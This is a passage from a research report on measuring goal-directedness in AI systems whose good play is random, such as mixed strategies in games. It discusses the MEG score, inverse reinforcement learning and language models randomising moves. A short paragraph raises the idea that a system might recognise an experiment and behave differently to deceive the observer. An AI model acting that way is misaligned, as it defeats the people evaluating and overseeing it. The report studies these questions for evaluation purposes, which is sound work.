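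Foster's instructions described the prizes but did not tell the models to win as much as possible, and nobody paid the prizes. A model might therefore play badly because it was not pursuing the goal, even if it could randomise. To test randomising separately, he also asked the models simply to choose one letter with a given probability and another otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time, even when its probability was only two thirds.

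Showing the models their own earlier choices made them balance the totals instead of drawing independently. When asked for a fifty-fifty mix, Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each letter in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. Independent draws would produce an even split in about 12 of the 48. A poker player who bluffs exactly once in every ten opportunities makes the same mistake.

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. All six used it almost every time in the letter task and came close to the required probabilities. The results varied in the game, where the models had to decide for themselves whether to use the tool. The first column of figures covers the games with the two larger prizes, except for Gemini, where it covers only the largest prize.

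| Model | Share of decisions with a random draw | Average error in choice frequencies, all prizes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | nearly all | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 19.1 |

Nemotron drew often but still chose badly as the mismatcher, so having a die does not ensure that a player uses the right probabilities. An opponent choosing the best response could expect to gain 4 to 14 per cent over the equilibrium payoff against the last four models in the table. Foster found no clear gain against the first two.

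These gains do not measure what the models lose, because the game is not zero-sum. A mismatcher who tosses a fair coin expects 1.5 times the base prize whatever the matcher does, the same as in equilibrium. But when the largest prize is available, the matcher can expect 4.5 times the base prize against this mismatcher, compared with 1.875 times in equilibrium.

Training a model to be a helpful assistant seems to make it more predictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compares base models, which have learned only to continue text, with aligned versions that were also trained to be assistants. The models played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see their probabilities. In some rounds, every aligned model gave one move a higher probability than the base models ever gave any move. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) proposes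 having the model first write a random-looking string and then use it like a seed to select a move.

### Strategic mixing and sampling noise

A game-playing system's moves can be random because its strategy requires a mix, or because its operator left some noise in how it selects them. A series of moves from one game may look the same in both cases, but we can tell the two apart by changing the payoffs. A strategic mix should change as the theory predicts, and an opponent who knows the mix and plays the best response to it should gain little. There is no reason to expect noise to change this way, and it protects a player only when it happens to be close to the right mix.

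Foster could make this comparison because he could adjust the downloadable models' temperature, a setting that controls how likely a model is to pick improbable tokens. Raising it pushed the models' choices towards an even split, which is correct for the matcher at every prize but for the mismatcher only at the smallest prize. An experimenter who tested only the matcher might conclude that a higher temperature improves strategic play, when it only makes the choices more even.

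An average can also make a predictable player look random. With the smallest prize, Gemma 4, playing as the matcher, chose whichever move the prompt listed first in all 1,440 games. Foster had listed each move first equally often, so Gemma 4 chose each move half the time, as equilibrium requires. An opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted every choice.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors is a poor test of strategy because a player with no strategy who picks evenly among the moves plays the equilibrium by accident. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports a study of six language models playing a version with different payoffs. A tie was worth 2 points to each player, but winning with rock earned 4 points and winning with paper only 3. The higher prize for rock makes scissors riskier and paper more useful, so the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter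 of the time each. Always playing rock earns an average of 2.33 points against a player who picks evenly, compared with 2 against one who plays the equilibrium.

DeepNash, a system trained to play Stratego, picks its moves at random, using probabilities derived from a neural network's output. The method that produced these probabilities gave every legal move some chance, including obvious blunders. Perolat and colleagues therefore removed the least likely moves during the later stages of training and filtered out remaining mistakes during play. They kept the more substantial probabilities because a Stratego player who always made the most likely move would be easy to predict.

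### What a training objective shows about a goal

The records of the engineers who trained a game-playing system show what they rewarded. Self-play training increases the probability of moves that lead to wins. If the system learned to bluff in the right proportion through this training, we can explain the bluffing by its contribution to winning.

A reward for winning can be enough to produce very strong play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that plays a fast strategy game with hidden information and was rewarded only for the result of each game. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

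Other systems have mixed objectives. In Ataraxos, the network that arranges the pieces received a direct bonus for high entropy as well as a reward for winning, though the bonus shrank during training. Some of the variety in its arrangements may therefore be left over from the bonus and not help it win. The training objective doesn't show how much of the variety is useful. Testing that would require reducing the variety and checking whether opponents did better.

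The training objective also does not determine which goal, if any, the finished system pursues. A Stratego player can win by capturing the flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move. If almost all training games ended with a captured flag, a system that pursued only the flag would have earned nearly the same reward as one that pursued victory by either route. The two would behave differently only in positions where leaving the opponent without a legal move was the easier way to win.

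There are two ways to interpret KataGo's defeats. KataGo may have been trying to win throughout and misjudged positions it had rarely encountered. Or training may have given it a large set of responses that win in familiar positions, without any more general aim. Its designers rewarded winning in either case, so deciding which interpretation is right requires evidence about how KataGo behaves when conditions change.

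## Inferring a goal from unpredictable behaviour

KataGo's designers know what they rewarded, but an observer without that knowledge has to infer a system's goal, if it has one, from its behaviour. Several researchers have tried to turn this inference into a calculation, mostly by making Dennett's intentional stance precise. They treat a system as pursuing a goal to the extent that assuming it does helps to predict its behaviour. Good randomising removes the regularities these methods rely on, so a player who is trying hard to win can get a very low score.

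### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The observer chooses a decision to examine and a possible goal, represented by a utility function that gives every outcome a number. MEG measures how much better the observer can predict the decision by assuming that the system pursues this goal than by guessing at random.

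An agent may pursue a goal without being very good at it, so the observer needs predictions for every level of skill. For each average payoff that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it with the highest entropy. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its success rate. For a single decision, such a policy chooses each option d with a probability proportional to

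exp(β × expected payoff of d),

where β measures how strongly the agent favours better options. If β is zero, all options are equally likely. If β is very large, the agent almost always takes the best one. With n options, and m_β(d) for the probability that this formula gives to option d, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max_β E_π[log m_β(d) − log(1/n)].

E_π is the average over the options that π chooses, and the logarithms are natural. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the choice, and the second measures how well a random guess predicts it.

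In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives a probability of 0.8 to the direction of the cheese. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options.

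MacDermott and colleagues also tested the score in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a target without falling off a cliff. The more often the agent made a random move instead of its best one, the lower it scored. The score also fell when they enlarged the target area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a purpose.

Nobody in that world is trying to predict the agent, so a random move is a worse move. In a contest, where an opponent is trying to predict the agent, it may not be. Proposition 3.2 of MacDermott and colleagues' paper states that a policy that picks evenly among its options always scores zero. Tossing a fair coin is the equilibrium strategy in matching pennies, so someone who plays perfectly gets the lowest possible score for any goal an observer might propose. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed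 policy over a purely random one. In that sense the zero is correct, because an observer can't tell from a series of fair coin tosses whether the person tossing wants to win.

### Scoring a penalty kicker

The scores below are this report's own calculations, which apply the paper's definition to the invented penalty kick, with scoring as the kicker's goal.

Suppose the keeper dives left 60 per cent of the time. A kick to the left then scores with probability 0.66 and a kick to the right with probability 0.82. Because there are only two options and one is better, any mix of them corresponds exactly to some value of β. The best prediction is therefore the kicker's own mix, and the score is log 2 minus the entropy of that mix. A kicker who always goes right has an entropy of zero and scores log 2, or 0.693. The equilibrium mix, which goes left one time in three, has an entropy of 0.6365 and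 scores 0.057.

This difference makes some sense because always going right is the best response to this keeper, and the mix averages about 0.05 fewer goals per kick. But the mix protects the kicker if the keeper starts to dive right more often, and the score doesn't measure that protection.

If the keeper dives left one time in three, kicks to the left and right both score with probability 0.767. Every policy then has the same chance of scoring, so knowing the kicker's goal doesn't help predict which way they will kick. Every policy, including always kicking right, therefore gets a predictive score of zero.

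The result changes if we treat the choice of a mix as the decision. Suppose the kicker can go left with probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the keeper learns which and makes the best response. The scoring rates are then 0.70, 0.767, 0.633 and 0.50. A kicker who always chooses the 1/3 mix takes the best of the four options and gets the maximum score of log 4, or 1.386. A kicker who always goes right takes the second-best option and scores only 0.144, because the formula can give that option a probability of at most 29 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess.

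| Kicker's policy | One kick, keeper dives left 60% of the time | One kick, equilibrium keeper | Choice of mix, best-responding keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.693 | 0 | 0.144 |
| Left one time in three | 0.057 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Always left | 0.693 | 0 | 1.386 |

A kicker who always goes left gets a top MEG score while doing as badly as possible. This happens because β can be negative, so MEG rates consistent failure as highly as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple remedy of making the score negative if the policy does worse than random choice.

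Whether the equilibrium kicker looks purposeful therefore depends on what the observer counts as the decision. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scores depend heavily on the variables the observer chooses. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the possible goals include taking the policy's own actions, as when we explain that a kicker always goes right because they want to go right. A score can also be misleadingly low because the observer has left out something the system is trying to affect. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean there is no goal. In the penalty game, an observer who looks only at single kicks leaves out the keeper's ability to learn.

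Treating the mix as the decision also creates problems. The maximum score depends on the number of options, and with ten mixes it would be log 10, or 2.303, so we can't compare scores from decisions with different numbers of options. The observer also can't see a mix directly, so they have to estimate it from many kicks, and they need a separate reason to think the keeper would respond to it.

### Random moves treated as mistakes

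MEG measures how well a proposed goal fits an agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is instead used to find the goal that fits best, by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. As Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the classical methods assume that the behaviour is optimal, and later ones allow for some randomness. They commonly use the exponential formula above, in which an agent usually takes the best option but sometimes a worse one.

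With such a method, a kicker who mixes on purpose will appear to be making mistakes. Suppose the method assumes that the kicker wants to score and that the keeper dives left 60 per cent of the time. Setting β to about 4.3 can then explain why one ball in three goes left, but it treats each of those kicks as a mistake that lowers the chance of scoring by 0.16.

The method does worse against an equilibrium keeper. Both kicks are equally good, so the formula predicts that the kicker will go left half the time whatever β is. To explain why the kicker goes left only a third of the time, the method has to change the goal. If β is still 4.3, it will infer a preference for kicking right, worth 0.16 of a goal, that the kicker doesn't have.

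In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning to decide whether a system is better described as an agent with a goal or as a device that reacts to its inputs. They start with a probability of one half for each description and update these probabilities after every move. Their test world is a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and takes an optimal move with probability 1 − ε, while a device's move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it.

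Many of the results are sensible. The calculation classified a system that ran in circles as a device and one that went straight to a balloon as an agent. A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away also counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

When the system moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a probability of 0.92 to "device" and 0.08 to "agent". Both descriptions predicted the moves slightly worse than simply giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter, so the verdict rests on a small difference in fit between two poor explanations. The best-fitting agent made a wrong move about 60 per cent of the time. In this model every move is either optimal or an error, and when several moves are equally good the agent chooses evenly among them. The model therefore cannot represent an agent that goes left one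 time in three because that is the best policy.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare picking a policy at random from all possible policies with picking a reward function at random and finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They score an observed policy by dividing the probability of getting it the second way by the probability of getting it the first way. They estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. In small artificial environments, one of the best clues was whether the policy kept the system in the same state, which policies made for a reward did less often.

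Xu and Rivera also adapted the idea to a language model, comparing versions given feedback on every token with versions given feedback on only one or ten tokens. A classifier could partly distinguish them by their internal activity, even on a new set of mathematics problems. But the score is defined using small environments in which the system has no opponent and can see its whole situation. Some deterministic policy is always optimal there, so the score gives no reason to expect a purposeful system to randomise.

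### The player who doesn't think about the opponent

Behavioural game theory, which models how people actually play, often treats randomness in a similar way. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) describe several such models in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*. Some assume that players make errors, and that they choose a worse option more often when it is only slightly worse. Others give each player a level of reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

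Most researchers assume that level-0 players choose evenly among their moves. This is a natural way to represent someone who ignores the opponent, but in matching pennies it is also the equilibrium strategy, so a person who has not thought about the game will produce the same record as a person who has solved it. Higher-level players can't be distinguished either, because a level-1 player who faces an even mix is indifferent between heads and tails and, in the model, also chooses evenly.

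In the penalty game, the model doesn't produce the equilibrium mix at any of the lower levels. Level-1 and level-2 kickers always go right, and level-3 kickers always go left. Only an average over different kickers could match the equilibrium rate of one ball in three.

### Working back from play to payoffs

Inverse game theory takes the opponent into account. It assumes that the observed play is an equilibrium and looks for payoffs that would make it one. Mixed strategies make this difficult because a player's probabilities have to make the opponent indifferent. If a kicker goes left a third of the time, we can infer something about the keeper's payoffs but nothing directly about the kicker's.

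Let a and b be the chance of a goal when the kicker goes left and the keeper dives left or right, and let c and d be the same chances when the kicker goes right. The keeper is indifferent when ap + c(1 − p) = bp + d(1 − p), which gives

p/(1 − p) = (c − d)/(b − a).

The original figures were 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, so the ratio is 0.2/0.4 and p is 1/3. Payoffs of 0.2, 1.2, 1 and 0.5, treated as points instead of probabilities, give a ratio of 0.5/1, so p is again 1/3. Infinitely many other tables give the same p. We could tell these two games apart by watching the keeper, who dives left one time in three in the first and seven times in fifteen in the second.

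Even knowing both players' probabilities, an observer can't tell whether the kicker wants to score. Suppose the kicker is trying to miss and the keeper is trying to let the ball in. Reversing the sign of every payoff leaves equally good options equally good, so the equilibrium is the same. Each player still chooses left one time in three, and the scoring rate is still 0.767. After ten thousand penalties, an observer still couldn't tell from the moves or the results which of the two games the players were playing. People who watch football know that kickers want to score, but they don't learn this from the proportions of left and right.

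### Changing the game

An observer who can change the game can learn much more about a player's goal than one who can only watch. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A company that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that is the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

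Kenton and colleagues criticise Orseau and colleagues' approach because it considers only what a system actually does, and so may wrongly classify a lucky accident like the rock as an agent. They add that it works badly when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because the descriptions of these are already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten them.

In the main example, a mouse goes left or right on slippery ice, and the cheese is usually on the right. An experimenter moves the cheese to the left for long enough that the mouse can learn about it, then checks whether the mouse's choices change. To test what the mouse wants, the experimenter can also make its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

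Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals under certain assumptions, two of which are hard to combine in a game with a mixed equilibrium. One is that agents play an equilibrium after every change the experimenter makes. The other is that an agent with several equally good rules always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order, so that it never switches without a reason. In the penalty game, all rules are equally good for the kicker at equilibrium. If the kicker gets better at shooting left, the equilibrium probability of going left falls from 33 to 31 per cent, but a kicker who follows a fixed order would keep the old rule. The proof therefore doesn't cover such games. The conflict disappears if the keeper learns the kicker's mix and responds to it, because one mix is then strictly best for the kicker.

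Wright and Leyton-Brown use a similar test to define strategic behaviour. A strategic player must respond at least minimally to their own payoffs and, in some game, must behave differently if the other players' payoffs changed but their own did not. Equilibrium play passes this test. A player who maximises the payoff they can guarantee themselves, as von Neumann recommended, fails it because that calculation uses only their own payoffs. In a zero-sum game, the two kinds of player may still behave identically.

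A further calculation with the penalty table shows how experiments could separate kickers who all send one ball in three to the left:

- The equilibrium player faces a keeper who also plays the equilibrium, but will exploit a keeper who always dives the same way.
- The cautious player maximises their own guarantee, whoever the keeper is.
- The error-prone player tries to score against a keeper who dives left 60 per cent of the time, and follows the exponential formula with β at about 4.3.
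- The habitual player rolls a die and doesn't care about the result.

The table gives the percentage of kicks each player would send left after a change. When only the payoffs change, the error-prone player's keeper still dives left 60 per cent of the time.

| Change | Equilibrium | Cautious | Error-prone | Habitual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Goals on the left are worth 1.5 to the kicker, but still 1 to the keeper | 33 | 25 | 68 | 33 |
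| Goals on the left cost the keeper 1.5, but are still worth 1 to the kicker | 25 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| The keeper always dives left | 0 | 33 | 15 | 33 |

No single change separates all four. Changing only the keeper's payoffs or behaviour would not distinguish the cautious player, who wants to score, from the habitual one, who doesn't. Replacing the keeper with one who always dives left also helps show whether a kicker wants to score or miss, which watching equilibrium play could not. A kicker who exploits such a keeper will always go right if they want to score and always go left if they want to miss.

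The chimpanzee experiment was a test of this kind. When the matchers' rewards changed, the mismatchers adapted but the matchers did not. Neither a fixed habit nor simple errors would produce both results. When the language models that Foster tested played as the matcher, they behaved more like the error-prone kicker, because they went for the larger prize.

It is less clear how to apply the test to a system that has finished learning. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat will not adapt, so it is not an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. A Stratego program with a fixed policy would not bluff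 differently if we changed the value of a piece, but retraining it under the new rules would probably change how it bluffs.

A system might also recognise an experiment and behave differently as a result. A reader of *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, a forum post about inferring goals from behaviour, objected that a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way it was physically capable of, for instance to deceive someone. The post's author replied that the system must eventually behave in a goal-directed way to achieve its goal. That is reasonable, but an experimenter still would not know how long to wait.

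### Whether a measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well the observer's chosen formal model fits a system.

Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. No route is better than any other, so a mouse that is searching looks the same as one that is wandering about. Another of their examples is a mouse that wants to reach a black hole, which will swallow it whichever way it goes. They think such cases make the definition of MacDermott and colleagues too permissive, because every behaviour is then as good as the best. This objection seems too strong, since MEG gives all these mice a score of zero, not the maximum. But the score doesn't distinguish the searching mouse from the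 wandering one. The same problem arises with a kicker who faces an equilibrium keeper, because no choice of direction improves the chance of scoring.

An observer may also be unable to tell exactly which goal a system has. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Experiments can rule out some of these possibilities, for example by offering the mouse other food, but there is always a more detailed description of the goal left to test. Similarly, a kicker who wants to score and one who wants to win the match will usually take their penalties the same way.

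Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice is closer to a game. Both mice smell the cheese, and each can see what the other does. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, which creates a loop that ordinary causal diagrams do not allow. An observer can use game theory to handle the loop by looking for an equilibrium, but must first assume what kind of game the mice are playing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness becomes intractable once agents influence each other.

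This is a serious practical problem for large games, but not for small ones like the penalty kick, which we can calculate by hand. An experimenter can still estimate how much an opponent could gain by exploiting a policy in a large game, or change the payoffs and watch what happens, without solving the whole game.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human control of AI systems, responds to the worry that ascribing a goal is only an interpretation. It argues that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to a set of possible goals. Everyone who accepts the same decision, goal and keeper will calculate the same score of 0.057 for the equilibrium kicker. Dennett's view of the intentional stance was similar.

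Rajcic and Søgaard could accept much of this. They say they are open to such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where suitable. The remaining disagreement is about how much the assumptions matter. The penalty kick supports Rajcic and Søgaard on this point, because treating the mix as the decision, instead of the individual kick, reverses the ranking of the equilibrium kicker and the kicker who always goes right.

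They propose studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with several agents. They acknowledge that people's use of AI systems keeps changing, so a simulation that is realistic now may not be realistic later.

### Looking inside the system

Another way to rely less on behaviour is to examine how a system works internally. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this will work, because different systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They acknowledge that the type of classifier may partly explain this result. The experiment also used only raw weights, not the activity of a network while it performs a task.

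Arghal and colleagues examined the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's openly available language model, as it moved step by step through grids with walls. They recovered a rough internal map that included the positions of the model and its target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. They think such evidence is necessary because a model can fail from a lack of ability rather than a lack of purpose. Such a map could help show that a model was looking for a target even if it kept getting lost.

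Some of the model's errors also had a pattern. When a grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. An observer who treated all wrong moves as noise would have missed this pattern.

In larger grids with more walls, the model's moves became less accurate and their entropy rose, which Arghal and colleagues interpret as greater uncertainty. That interpretation makes sense in a maze, because the model gains nothing by hiding its route. In poker, high entropy could mean either that a player is unsure what to do or that they know how often to bluff.

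The same ambiguity affects FIT-Eval, a test that Chiappetta and Mahari proposed in 2026. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it rates an AI system's purpose partly by the "consistency of action trajectories across turns". A poker program that bluffs with half its losing hands will bet on one weak hand and check on the next, although its goal has not changed. Evaluators who looked for consistency in individual moves would rate it as less purposeful than a program that never bluffs. They could avoid this by checking whether the proportion of bluffs stays the same in similar situations and changes with the size of the bet.
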